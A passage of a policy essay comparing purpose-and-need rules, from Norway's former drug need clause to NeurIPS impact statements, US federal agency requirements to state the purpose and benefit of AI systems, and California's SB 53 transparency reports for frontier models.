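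Torbjørn Mork, then director of health, fought to keep the clause. The minister of social affairs backed him completely at first, but within a year the government was preparing for the trade negotiations and told Mork's directorate to plan for the change. Mork later publicly accused his superiors of using Europe as an excuse to go further than the agreement required. The government kept the relevant documents secret, even from opposition politicians who asked for them in Parliament.

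People whom Brooks and Geyer interviewed two decades later recalled that Norway fought hard to protect its state monopoly on alcohol sales and gave way on matters that voters cared about less, including the clause. They also said that most doctors had never been involved in running the clause and did not know it was about to disappear. These recollections came mostly from people who had worked for or with the medicines agency, but they fit the archival account. Norway gave up the clause to get a trade agreement, apparently without anyone first deciding that it had failed.

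### What the clause caused

Defenders of the clause most often cite the small number of drugs on the Norwegian market. Norway had about 2,200 drug products, compared with 7,000 to 25,000 in European countries outside the Nordic region. *Norway's National Drug Policy* (Andrew, Jøldal and Tomson, 1995) reports these figures and credits the need clause together with the restrictive attitude to combination drugs and the five-year limit on approvals. The effects of the first two are hard to separate because officials used the clause to refuse combination drugs.

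The comparison with non-Nordic countries also overstates the clause's effect. The other Nordic countries had small drug markets too, without a formal need clause, though Sweden and Iceland sometimes refused drugs as not "medically justified". Norway had only about 4.5 million people, so companies had less reason to apply there. The clause surely shortened the list, but it cannot explain the whole gap between 2,200 and 25,000.

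Events after 1994 support a modest estimate. Andrew and colleagues had predicted 3,000 to 4,000 products within a few years, but the market grew gradually. But as the clause's supporters had feared, Norway approved more near-copies of existing drugs, and fewer of its new approvals were noteworthy. One interviewee thought the loss of the five-year limit mattered more than the loss of the need test, because old drugs now stayed on the market even when better ones arrived.

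The claim that the clause kept prices down is weaker. Prices fell between 1994 and 2004, after the clause had ended. But this does not show that the clause had no effect on them, because the government was changing its pricing rules at about the same time. From 1993, for example, public insurance paid no more than the price of the cheapest equivalent drug.

The clause's record before repeal was also unimpressive. *Piller, prioritering og politikk* (Norges offentlige utredninger, 1997), the report of an official committee on drug reimbursement, found that the insurance scheme's spending on drugs rose by an average of 8 percent a year after inflation between 1990 and 1995, and the clause was in force for most of that time. The main cause was a shift to newer and more expensive drugs, which a need test would not stop if the drugs were better. The committee also cited a Swedish comparison that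 found higher prices in Norway than in some EU countries.

Hobæk and Lie make a more careful case about antibiotic resistance, arguing that the clause kept doctors from routinely prescribing certain antibiotics. Norwegian doctors seldom prescribed cephalosporins when they were widely used elsewhere, and still rely heavily on narrow-spectrum drugs. Other measures also helped. Norway required prescriptions for antibiotics and restricted some of them to hospitals, and reformers published treatment advice in every issue of the medical association's journal. The state wholesaler spent its surplus on drug information independent of industry.

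Antibiotic use kept falling between 2000 and 2010, long after the clause was repealed, either because habits formed under it persisted or because other policies had mattered more. Good evidence shows that the clause kept particular drugs out of routine use. It may plausibly have contributed to Norway's low rate of resistance, but no one has measured that effect.

Supporters also say that the clause encouraged drugs that do more for patients than existing ones. A 1990 study found that, by international standards, an unusually high share of the applications Norway received were for drugs that US regulators considered important advances. This suggests that companies chose not to submit their weaker products, but it does not show that they invented better ones. Norway's market was probably too small to change what multinational companies chose to research.

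### The undefined meaning of "need"

The clause was originally meant to keep out worthless remedies. Over the following decades, officials used it to limit the number of brands, discourage combination pills, slow the spread of resistant bacteria and protect the national supply of medicines. At some point the government asked the regulator to cut spending, and cost became an unwritten part of the test.

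This looks like scope creep, and it was possible because nobody had defined "need". Hobæk and Lie found that the health director deliberately left the word unexplained in the guidelines for applicants, to keep the regulator's freedom of action.

There is a good argument that this was a strength. In 1947 Evang's council could act on the danger of penicillin resistance while it was still hypothetical, without waiting for Parliament to pass a law. A 1938 statute listing every legitimate reason for refusal would not have mentioned penicillin resistance, because penicillin was not yet used as a drug. The new aims were also fairly close to the old one. The 1928 law set out to prevent unnecessary consumption, which includes overuse of antibiotics, and it had already linked a drug's price to its value.

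The same vagueness meant that a company could not know in advance what it had to prove. The strict test for cephalosporins did not apply to every class of drug, and much depended on what the anonymous consultants in each field believed. Brooks and Geyer report that the regulator had no duty to treat companies equally. One of the experts they interviewed called the system a "dictatorship". Opponents had raised a similar objection in 1964, when they complained of "purely discretionary judgments" in a proposal to abolish the clause.

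The secrecy was probably a more serious defect than the breadth. The board could have kept an open-ended standard and published its reasons for each refusal, so that the next applicant knew what to expect and outsiders could see when the board had added a new aim to the test. Evang would have lost some flexibility, because companies would have held the board to its earlier reasons. A regulator judging the need for AI models would also be tempted to keep its reasons secret. An undefined standard would let it respond to a danger that lawmakers had not foreseen, but would also let it refuse a model because of the model's effect on jobs without saying so.

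Norway could tolerate a vague rule partly because the people applying it were unusually trusted. In 1964 the medical association opposed abolishing the clause, and a survey ten years later found that few doctors wanted less government involvement. Norway also had little domestic drug industry to object.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that patients lose choices. Some have an unusual combination of diseases for which the approved treatments interact badly, and doctors may want several similar drugs available during an outbreak. Brooks and Geyer answer that the special licences dealt with such cases, and they quote Jøldal's conclusion that Norway restricted its list "without any adverse effects on patients". That is a strong claim from an interested party, and a patient whose doctor never thought of applying for a licence would not appear in any statistics. But at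 least two drugs that other countries withdrew after they harmed patients, benoxaprofen and ticrynafen, never reached the Norwegian market, and some observers credit the country's strict rules.

Critics also said that a need test would delay important drugs. Several evaluations found no significant delay for drugs of real therapeutic value and a longer wait for the others, which makes sense because the regulator did not fully evaluate drugs it considered unnecessary. The more recent worry in Norway is that companies will not launch their drugs there at all. In *EU agrees on new pharmaceutical legislation*, the Norwegian Medical Products Agency welcomes new European rules that could make launching a drug across the whole area a condition of approval.

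The objection about innovation is harder to settle. Drugs often improve in small steps, and a regulator who demands a significant advantage at every step may block the second step on the way to a much better fifth one. Near-copies can also push prices down. Brooks and Geyer (2015), in *Can a medical need clause help manage the growing costs*, reply that companies promote these drugs so heavily that spending tends to rise anyway, and that innovation should mean a benefit to patients rather than a new molecule. They cite a French review which found that only 12 percent of the new drugs and uses approved between 1981 and 2001 were therapeutic advances. (Their paper grew out of a project that Wemos, a group campaigning for such rules, had commissioned.)

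A 1985 article in the *British Medical Journal* pointed out that Norway had no innovative drug research departments and concluded that limited lists were incompatible with a research-based industry. Brooks and Geyer respond that Norway's industry had always been small and did not change noticeably after repeal. Norway's experience proves little for either side, because the country bought too few drugs to affect research elsewhere. It also doesn't show what would happen if a market the size of the United States adopted the clause.

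The objection that ended the clause was that it was a barrier to trade. A company with approval in Germany could be kept out of the Norwegian market for reasons unrelated to safety. This description is accurate, and Brooks and Geyer do not really contest it, but they dispute whether free trade in medicines should take priority over public health.

### From market approval to reimbursement

Norway still considers whether a new drug adds enough to existing treatments, but now mainly when deciding whether to pay for it. Brooks and Geyer describe this as a shift of control, after the rule's repeal, from market approval to hospital drug lists and public reimbursement. Public insurance had covered important medicines since 1953, through what Norwegians call blue prescriptions.

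In *Blue Prescriptions*, Trommald, Skancke and colleagues examined five disputed reimbursement decisions, including some they had taken part in. Officials increasingly considered how severe the disease was and whether the drug's benefits justified its cost. The regulator found too little proof that alendronate, a drug for brittle bones, was substantially better than an older product, and wanted to give it a similar price. The manufacturer, MSD, brought in lawyers, and specialists wrote to the ministry. Parliament then told the ministry to reject the regulator's advice and reimburse the drug without a formal application. Parliament also secured payment for interferon beta, a multiple sclerosis drug, after the regulator had questioned whether it had any clinically important effect. The ministry kept its restrictions on a third drug, montelukast for asthma, despite similar lobbying.

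These cases were among the most controversial, so pressure probably succeeded less often overall than it did here. But Evang's meetings had been closed, whereas companies and patient groups could now see who made the decision and take their case to politicians.

The meaning of "need" had also changed. When some members of Parliament resisted cost-effectiveness tests and said that decisions should rest on need alone, they meant the needs of sick people, which are a reason to pay for a drug. Under the old clause, "need" had meant a gap in the country's stock of medicines, and officials had usually refused drugs on the grounds that there wasn't one.

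Other countries have also considered whether a new drug is needed when deciding on payment. Since 2011 Germany has rated how much each new drug adds to existing treatment. By September 2013 it had made 78 such judgments and found no added benefit in 55 percent and a major benefit in none. The Norwegian board might have kept many of the drugs with no added benefit off the market. In Germany such drugs can stay on sale, but their makers have to accept a price set by reference to existing drugs.

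## Impact statements at an AI research conference

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its likely effects on society, good and bad. This rule was much weaker than Norway's, which let officials refuse a drug because nobody needed it. A year later NeurIPS made the statement optional. Several groups have studied the statements, so the episode is a rough natural experiment in how AI researchers respond when they must account for benefits and harms, and whether they continue when they don't have to.

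The rule differed from a purpose-and-need rule in two ways. Authors did not have to say why anyone needed their work, and they usually wrote the statement after finishing the research.

### The 2020 requirement

The conference's chairs wanted researchers to think about "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as useful applications, according to *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021). The statement did not count toward the eight-page limit, so researchers could write as much as they liked. If their work was highly theoretical, or too general to have a particular application, they could say that the section did not apply.

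The reviewers who judged the technical work also read the impact statement. They marked it as adequate, partly adequate or inadequate under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020). They answered separately whether the paper raised ethical concerns, and had to keep their overall score independent of that answer.

The conference told authors in advance that it would not reject a paper solely for a weak impact statement. The statement was a disclosure requirement, but a separate ethics review could still lead to a harmful project's rejection. That year, the organizers sent thirteen papers to ethics reviewers, rejected four over ethical concerns and accepted seven on conditions, such as removing a problematic dataset.

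### What authors wrote

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They counted any statement longer than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones by hand. They classified 185 papers, or 10 percent, as having opted out, though 45 of those cases were ambiguous.

The statements ranged from two words ("Not applicable") to 4,337 words, with a median of 138. The mean was 169 words, close to the 191 words of the example that NeurIPS had given authors. Some authors also closely followed the four bullet points in the conference's template. People who have to write an unfamiliar document often copy the model they are given, which can lead to boilerplate.

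To compare benefits with harms, Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". They call this a crude measure. It misses benefits that authors only implied, and some of the words have technical meanings in this field, as in "false positive". The statements favored benefits, but modestly, and 80 percent used at least one of the negative words.

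Nanayakkara and colleagues sorted a sample of 300 statements by theme. Bias came up in 24 percent, robustness and reliability in 21 percent, privacy in 19 percent, the environment in 10 percent and labor in 6 percent. Some authors left out harms or said there were none, and others discussed only the effects on their own technical field. The figure for labor is strikingly low, given that many people expect AI to replace workers. Authors seem to have written mostly about harms that their colleagues already recognized.

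Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*. About three quarters of them had submitted a paper, and most of those had spent less than two hours on the statement. More than 75 percent believed that reviewers had ignored it, and almost 90 percent found it unclear how reviewers would judge it. One respondent expected the statements to "become pro forma with time", because authors could take inspiration from earlier papers. Another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." The survey was small, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer it, but the low effort is consistent with the length of the statements.

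### General methods and particular applications

Ashurst and colleagues sorted the papers by subject and found that opt-outs were far more common among theoretical papers than applied ones.

| Main subject area | Papers | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |

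Three quarters of the theorists wrote something even though they were allowed not to. Some survey respondents felt their work was so far from practical use that the exercise was speculation. That is a fair complaint about, say, a proof that an algorithm converges. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) also says the downstream uses of foundational research are notoriously hard to foresee.

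The complaint is weaker when it comes from people who have built a general-purpose system. The 4,337-word statement belonged to the paper that introduced GPT-3, an early large language model and probably one of the most general systems at the conference. The statement covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and a few of the researchers had worked mainly on that analysis. The model's generality did not prevent them from being specific about harm, though the analysis took people and time that a small university group may not have. Describing possible harms is also easier than showing a need, and the GPT-3 statement does not prove that the researchers could have said which problem made the model worth building.

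Authors in other general fields often attributed any harm to the field as a whole. In a 2021 paper on grouping similar data points, the authors wrote that such methods can have fairness and privacy problems but that they did not expect their own work to add new ones. This may well be true of each individual paper, but if every author in the field argues this way, nobody has to deal with the harm. A frontier developer could similarly argue that its next model carries only the risks of models already on sale.

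### When the statement became optional

The 2021 chairs replaced the statement with a checklist. They explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. The checklist covered topics such as reproducibility and limitations, and asked whether authors had discussed their work's possible negative effects on society. Authors could answer no without risking rejection for it. Any discussion of these effects now counted toward the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine.

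In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) found impact statements in 768 of the 2021 papers, or 32.9 percent, compared with about 90 percent in 2020. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Liu and colleagues used software that searched for phrases such as "societal impact" and could have missed statements worded differently. They checked a dozen of the papers it had passed over and found no omissions. The new page limit probably also discouraged some authors. Even so, the drop is so large that many authors must have written a statement in 2020 only because they had to.

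Researchers who still wrote impact statements did so by choice, which might have made the statements better. Liu and colleagues read 340 statements to develop their categories, then coded a random sample of 231. Although the conference now asked about negative effects, 36 percent of the sample discussed positive ones. Researchers often raised the same few dangers, such as deepfakes, fake news and surveillance. They blamed malicious users for the harm in 14 percent of statements, and in 18 percent they warned against using the method for the wrong task or in the wrong setting. Many left the problem to practitioners or future research.

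Only 11 percent proposed a way to reduce the harm, and some of these proposals were empty. One paper acknowledged that others could use its algorithm to identify and discriminate against minorities, but its proposal, that people should ensure nobody used the algorithm for harmful purposes, would fit almost any paper at the conference.

### Whether any research changed

In five of the 231 statements (2.2 percent), the authors had done something about the harm they described. Even these cases may not show that the rule changed what researchers did. In one, the authors worried about the environmental harm from training a common type of model and pointed to their own faster algorithm as the remedy. They presumably developed it because faster algorithms are useful, and would have published it without the rule.

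Ethics reviewers had slightly more success. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, report that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs, who wanted the process to be "educational, not prohibitive", accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes and rejected one on ethical grounds. Liu and colleagues read 96 of the ethics reviews and found that reviewers recommended adding material to the paper in two thirds of them and removing something in 6 percent. In one case the authors agreed to change the research itself by replacing a dataset that its creators had withdrawn, but they did so because an outsider objected and not through their own reflection.

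Chance played a large part in which papers faced such objections. As an experiment, the conference sent 882 papers to two separate committees. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

The best recent evidence comes from ICLR, another large AI conference, which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, searched 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 that reviewers had flagged for ethics review. Of these, 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected. The researchers then looked for later versions of the same projects, confirmed 446 by hand, and compared each version with the original objection.

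In 217 cases the authors changed nothing related to the objection. In another 153 they mainly changed the wording, for instance by adding a paragraph on harms. Together these make up 83 percent of the cases. In the other 76 the authors changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing personal identifiers, obtaining consent or restricting access to data. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version.

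The 83 percent figure comes from a sample that would exclude authors who abandoned a project because of an objection. Some objections were probably mistaken, so changing nothing was the right response to them. When two ethics reviewers read the same flagged NeurIPS paper in 2021, both found no ethical issue about 35 percent of the time. On the other hand, some of the 76 projects may have changed for unrelated reasons, and there was no comparison group of papers without flags.

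The study tested reviewers' objections, not authors' own impact statements. Reviewers can lower a paper's score, so their objections should have more influence than a paragraph that authors write about their own work. If objections seldom change the research, the paragraph probably changes it even less often.

Timing is a large part of the problem. By the time reviewers read a paper, the authors have usually collected the data and run the experiments, and only the text is still easy to change. Nishi and colleagues suggest an ethics review before the full paper. Funders of pathogen research could intervene much earlier, and in one case moved a project's money to safer methods before the riskier work began. A purpose statement due before a training run would have the same advantage, if someone could act on it.

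### Reflection and norms

Defenders of the 2020 rule can argue that it was never meant to stop projects. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) calls impact statements a positive step toward acknowledging the social responsibility of people who build AI, and points out that researchers can no longer presume their work does net good. On this view, the benefit comes from the thinking authors do and from changes in what the field regards as normal.

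Some evidence suggests that people did think. Several survey respondents valued the exercise, one because it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". About 16 percent of responding authors, only about six people, had sought help from outside their team. Ashurst and colleagues treat the fact that 90 percent wrote a statement as a sign of reflection. That seems generous, since a person can write 138 words on a compulsory topic without thinking hard. Liu and colleagues suggest that the exercise could backfire, because authors who repeatedly describe harms as outside their control may come to believe it.

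The effect on norms is easier to see. The computer vision conference CVPR began encouraging authors to discuss social consequences, and ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language technology, based much of its checklist on the NeurIPS one. A third of NeurIPS authors still wrote a statement in 2021, when it was optional. Presumably few had done so before 2020, so the one compulsory year may have had a lasting effect. Ashurst and colleagues reasonably say that one year, with little guidance and few examples, was too short to judge what such a rule could achieve.

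However, it was mostly the practice of asking authors about impacts that spread. The current NeurIPS checklist, reproduced in *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), requires little in an answer. The conference rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but authors may generally answer "No" or "N/A" to any question if they add a sentence or two of justification. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) answered "N/A" on broader impacts, explaining that its method could speed up the development of neural networks and so shared the many risks of advancing AI, but that the paper had not discussed any harms.

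ICML, the third of the large general conferences, has kept a separate impact statement. *Tool-Genesis* (2026) reproduces a template that appears to be ICML's. The template makes the statement compulsory but supplies a text that authors may copy word for word when the consequences are already well established. The text says that the work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This goes further than the pathogen reviews, where officials repeated the language of their own criteria, because the organizers wrote the boilerplate for authors to use.

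ICML's 2026 review form has reviewers assess whether authors have adequately discussed limitations and possible harms, and it reserves the two highest recommendations for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations. This gives authors some reason to take the question seriously, although a reviewer who accepts the standard text as adequate has no reason to ask for more.

Statements can be weak even in fields where the harms are easy to name. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that authors underused ethics statements and often failed to engage with the implications of their work. It recommends showing authors good examples and collecting the statement a week before the full paper is due. The earlier deadline might improve the writing, but a week is far too short to redesign a project.

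### Statements drafted by AI

In 2026, ICML allowed authors to have a language model write the impact statement, provided they remain responsible for everything in the paper. It treats low-quality AI-generated text as possible misconduct. The policy covers the whole paper and has no special rule for impact statements.

AI drafting could make the statements better for readers. In the 2020 survey, 92 percent of respondents said examples would have helped, and some felt unqualified to judge the effects of their work. Authors can use a model to find possible harms they had not considered, and a theorist can do this as easily as someone working on medical images.

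Having a model write the statement also undermines the argument from reflection, because the authors may not have thought about harm themselves. Length and detail used to be at least weak evidence of effort, and Ashurst and colleagues used length to measure engagement. A model can produce a long, detailed statement in seconds, so a reviewer would have to question the authors, or look at what they did differently as a result, to find out whether they had thought about harm.

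Whether AI drafting matters depends on the statement's purpose, which the conferences never settled. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* noted early on that the purpose might be to raise awareness, anticipate effects, identify unethical research or encourage reflection. A good AI draft could serve the first three purposes about as well as a human draft, but it could not reflect for the authors.

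## Stated purpose and expected benefit for AI in US agencies

Since 2024, US federal agencies have had to record the purpose and expected benefit of certain AI systems before relying on them. No other rule for AI comes closer to a purpose-and-need requirement. An agency that does not comply must stop using the system, a sanction the NeurIPS impact statement lacked. The rule covers the government's own use of AI, so the party that must state the purpose is an agency, such as the tax service.

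The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets the rule by memo. The Biden administration issued the first version, M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

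### From a proposed use to a signature

Under M-25-21, an agency first decides whether a use of AI is "high-impact". A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that fifteen categories of use qualify, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and detecting benefit fraud. An official can rebut the presumption in writing. Under M-24-10, only the agency's chief AI officer could do so, and only after a documented risk assessment. The rule doesn't cover national security systems or most basic research, and it exempts small pilots if the chief AI officer certifies them.

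Before deploying a high-impact use, the agency must complete an impact assessment. It covers the intended purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment and adds comments. An official then signs to accept the risk. OMB encourages agencies to choose an official who is accountable for the use's "mission outcome", who may also be the person who most wants the tool.

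The agency must support the claimed benefit with specific metrics or a qualitative analysis. M-24-10 gave lower costs, shorter waits and less risk to human life as examples, and called for measures that the agency could check after deployment. M-25-21 mentions costs and customer experience but covers later checks only through a general duty to monitor performance.

The chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver. Without a waiver, the agency must discontinue a high-impact use that does not comply. Under M-25-21, a significant change in a system's intended purpose also counts as a modification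 that calls for reassessment.

### What happened to the comparison with alternatives

M-24-10 required agencies to compare AI with alternatives only when they could not quantify its benefit. Those agencies had to show that AI was "better suited to accomplish the relevant task as compared to alternative strategies". For example, a benefits office that expected a chatbot to cut telephone waits by ten minutes could cite that figure without considering whether hiring more clerks would cut them further.

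M-25-21 still requires a comparison, but agencies must now assess the benefit "as compared to existing agency processes". This requirement is broader in that it applies to every high-impact use, whether or not the agency has quantified the benefit. But the existing process is often the easiest alternative to improve on, because agencies tend to look for a new tool when the old method works badly. Under a similar rule, a county proposing a four-lane bridge would compare it only with the corroded bridge already standing, not with a stronger two-lane bridge.

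M-24-10 also required agencies to weigh the benefits against the risks, and not to use the AI if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks. An independent evaluator inside the agency had to check that balance. This was close to an own-purpose gate in which the agency reviewed itself. M-25-21 omits both requirements. It can still stop a use that lacks safeguards, but an agency only has to document the benefit, and a small benefit is no longer a reason to refuse.

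### What agencies reported and what they stopped

The most recent reports concern AI uses that agencies left out of their public inventories or classed as low-risk. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general found that a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans was missing from the agency's inventory. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and OMB's list of high-impact uses includes both loans and fraud detection. In August, the Office of Personnel Management had advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

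The latest full inventory, for 2025, lists more than 3,600 AI uses, 69 percent more than in 2024, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Agencies classed 445 uses, or 12.3 percent, as high-impact. In 2024 they had placed 351, or 16.5 percent, in the equivalent Biden-era categories. Some of the growth came from fuller reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began listing research projects, as FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* explains.

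AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which recalculates the counts from OMB's data, lists 314 uses as retired. This is weak evidence of the rule's effect, because agencies drop projects for many reasons. For example, one technology team at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) paused or suspended its support for 10 of its 11 AI projects in 2025 because it had lost staff and contracts.

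Better evidence comes from the April 3, 2026, deadline for high-impact uses to comply with M-25-21. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs had moved four high-impact uses out of deployment and kept 90. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short, and NASA said it had removed such uses. The State Department retired one high-impact pilot, although a spokesperson said it had decommissioned nothing. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update.

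The deadline probably stopped a few uses, but FedScoop describes no case in which an agency dropped one because its benefit was too small. Some agencies also avoided the requirements by reclassifying uses as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system.

The only waiver that FedScoop describes let Los Alamos National Laboratory skip the independent review of a document-search tool. The tool apparently did not need a waiver, because the Energy Department had classed it as not high-impact. Agencies may rarely ask for waivers because labeling a use as not high-impact is easier. The 2025 inventory includes 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that agencies decided were not.

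Many of these decisions depend on the phrase "principal basis". An agency can argue that a person makes the final decision and the AI only informs it. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded, nine of them for law enforcement at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, agencies justified the downgrade by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. M-24-10 had used the phrase too, but according to Brookings, agencies in 2024 also had to flag AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome.

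The stricter 2024 rule had little time to work, because OMB replaced it four months after its requirements took effect on December 1, 2024. OMB had also granted year-long extensions for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. That is more than half of the 351 uses the rule covered by the final count. Agencies said they needed more time partly because it was difficult to complete the impact assessments, in which they had to state the purpose and benefit.

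### Four entries

The public sees a shorter justification for each use. The inventory form in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes the question "What problem is the AI intended to solve?", followed by one about expected benefits. These questions roughly cover need and purpose, and they apply to ordinary uses as well as high-impact ones. The form has no field for metrics or for a comparison with other methods. Those belong in the impact assessment, which OMB does not require agencies to publish.

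Three examples come from the IRS, whose inventory GAO audited and summarized in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The most specific example covers tools that extract data from scanned paper tax forms. The stated benefits include making the data available digitally and saving money on manual transcription and storage. Someone with access to the IRS's accounts could compare the cost of processing a form before and after the tools were introduced, and check the error rate. The example also shows how the two memos differ. The existing process is typing in the data, while an alternative strategy might be to persuade more people to file electronically.

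Another kind of tool reads the agency's old computer code, explains what it does and drafts a modern replacement. One works on the Business Master File, which runs on a 60-year-old programming language. The need is clear. A reader could check one claimed benefit, that the agency will need fewer staff who know the old languages. The other, that modernization will finish "up to years sooner", is much harder to test because it includes no original completion date and "up to" would cover almost any result.

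The generic entry is for a tool that analyzes past tax appeals. GAO summarizes its goal as "improving future examinations and appeals outcomes". That could mean fewer appeals, faster appeals, more wins for the IRS or fairer results for taxpayers, and some of these conflict. A reader would not know which measure should change if the tool worked.

The last example is from the Department of Health and Human Services, where the Administration for Children and Families uses two tools to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity programs, according to FedScoop. The purpose is clear, and a reader could ask how many grants the tools flagged and how often staff overruled them. Whether the tools are needed depends on one's view of the orders. A reviewer with the power to judge public need would have to take a side, but the agency only has to give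 its own view in the inventory.

### Missing and uninformative answers

GAO found that the IRS had not stated how more than a quarter of the 126 active AI uses in its inventory would benefit the agency. The inventory also omitted several AI tools that contractors supplied to help build criminal cases. The IRS agreed to improve its quality checks. Its AI governance team lost more than three quarters of its staff in 2025, which may explain some of the gaps, but agencies' inventories had similar problems before then. When GAO audited the 2022 inventories, it found that only five agencies had provided complete information for every use, while the other fifteen had gaps or errors.

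Agencies reported even less about safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked some of the required risk information. AI Analytics counted 37 high-impact uses with a finished impact assessment and 91 with one in progress, while 317 entries had no answer. Agencies did not have to answer for many of those 317 because the uses were not yet in operation. An agency may also have completed an assessment without reporting it, so the blanks are stronger evidence that agencies failed to disclose information than that they failed to consider benefit.

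GAO found the required information in the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 AI inventory, but the entries include little about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. Offices within the department also interpret the rules differently. Brookings reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked uses as not high-impact when the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection classified similar uses as high-impact.

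### Buying a tool for one task

Agencies and frontier developers are in different positions, which is the usual reply to a critic who could take these blanks as proof that a purpose rule for developers would fail. An agency that buys a tool to read tax forms knows who will use it, on which documents, and how staff do the work now. OMB defines an AI use case as a "specific scenario", so the same model can appear in many entries with a different purpose in each. A developer has no single task to describe and no existing process to compare with.

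This reply explains why the rule suits agencies, but it makes their record look worse, because they had the easier question and many left it blank or answered it vaguely. Weak enforcement is probably a large part of the reason. OMB collects the inventories, but the agency that wants the tool also decides whether it is high-impact, reviews the assessment and accepts the risk. Drug companies write much more precise claims because an outside regulator can refuse to approve the product. A developer facing such a regulator would have a stronger reason to be specific than the IRS had.

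The agencies' advantage also shrinks when they buy general-purpose tools. OMB lets them report twenty common uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarizing reports and generating code, because it considers it impracticable to list every such use individually. Unless one of these uses is high-impact, agencies don't have to say what problem it solves. At a conference covered by FedScoop, an OMB official said that more than three quarters of the major agencies had given a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025.

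A frontier developer's statement of intended use has to cover all of these tasks at once. A law modeled on the federal memos would avoid that difficulty by placing the duty on the hospitals, banks and agencies that use a model, separately for each task, but it would not cover the decision to train the model.

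## What frontier developers already state about intended use

Federal agencies state a purpose for each task they give an AI system. California requires a broader statement from the companies that train the most capable models. Since January 2026, its frontier model law, SB 53, has required them to publish "the intended uses of the frontier model" when they release one. The statements that large developers published in 2026 are mostly a sentence or two long.

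### What California asks for

California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

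The developer does not have to explain why anyone needs the model, what good it will do or whether an existing model would serve as well. It can write the entry after training, when it has already spent most of the money. A model that the company uses only internally needs no entry. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's staff were using GPT-6 Astra before customers could, and the law did not require the company to say publicly what they were using it for.

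The law requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework, the document describing how it manages catastrophic risk, to publish a justification within 30 days. It does not require the developer to justify building a more powerful model.

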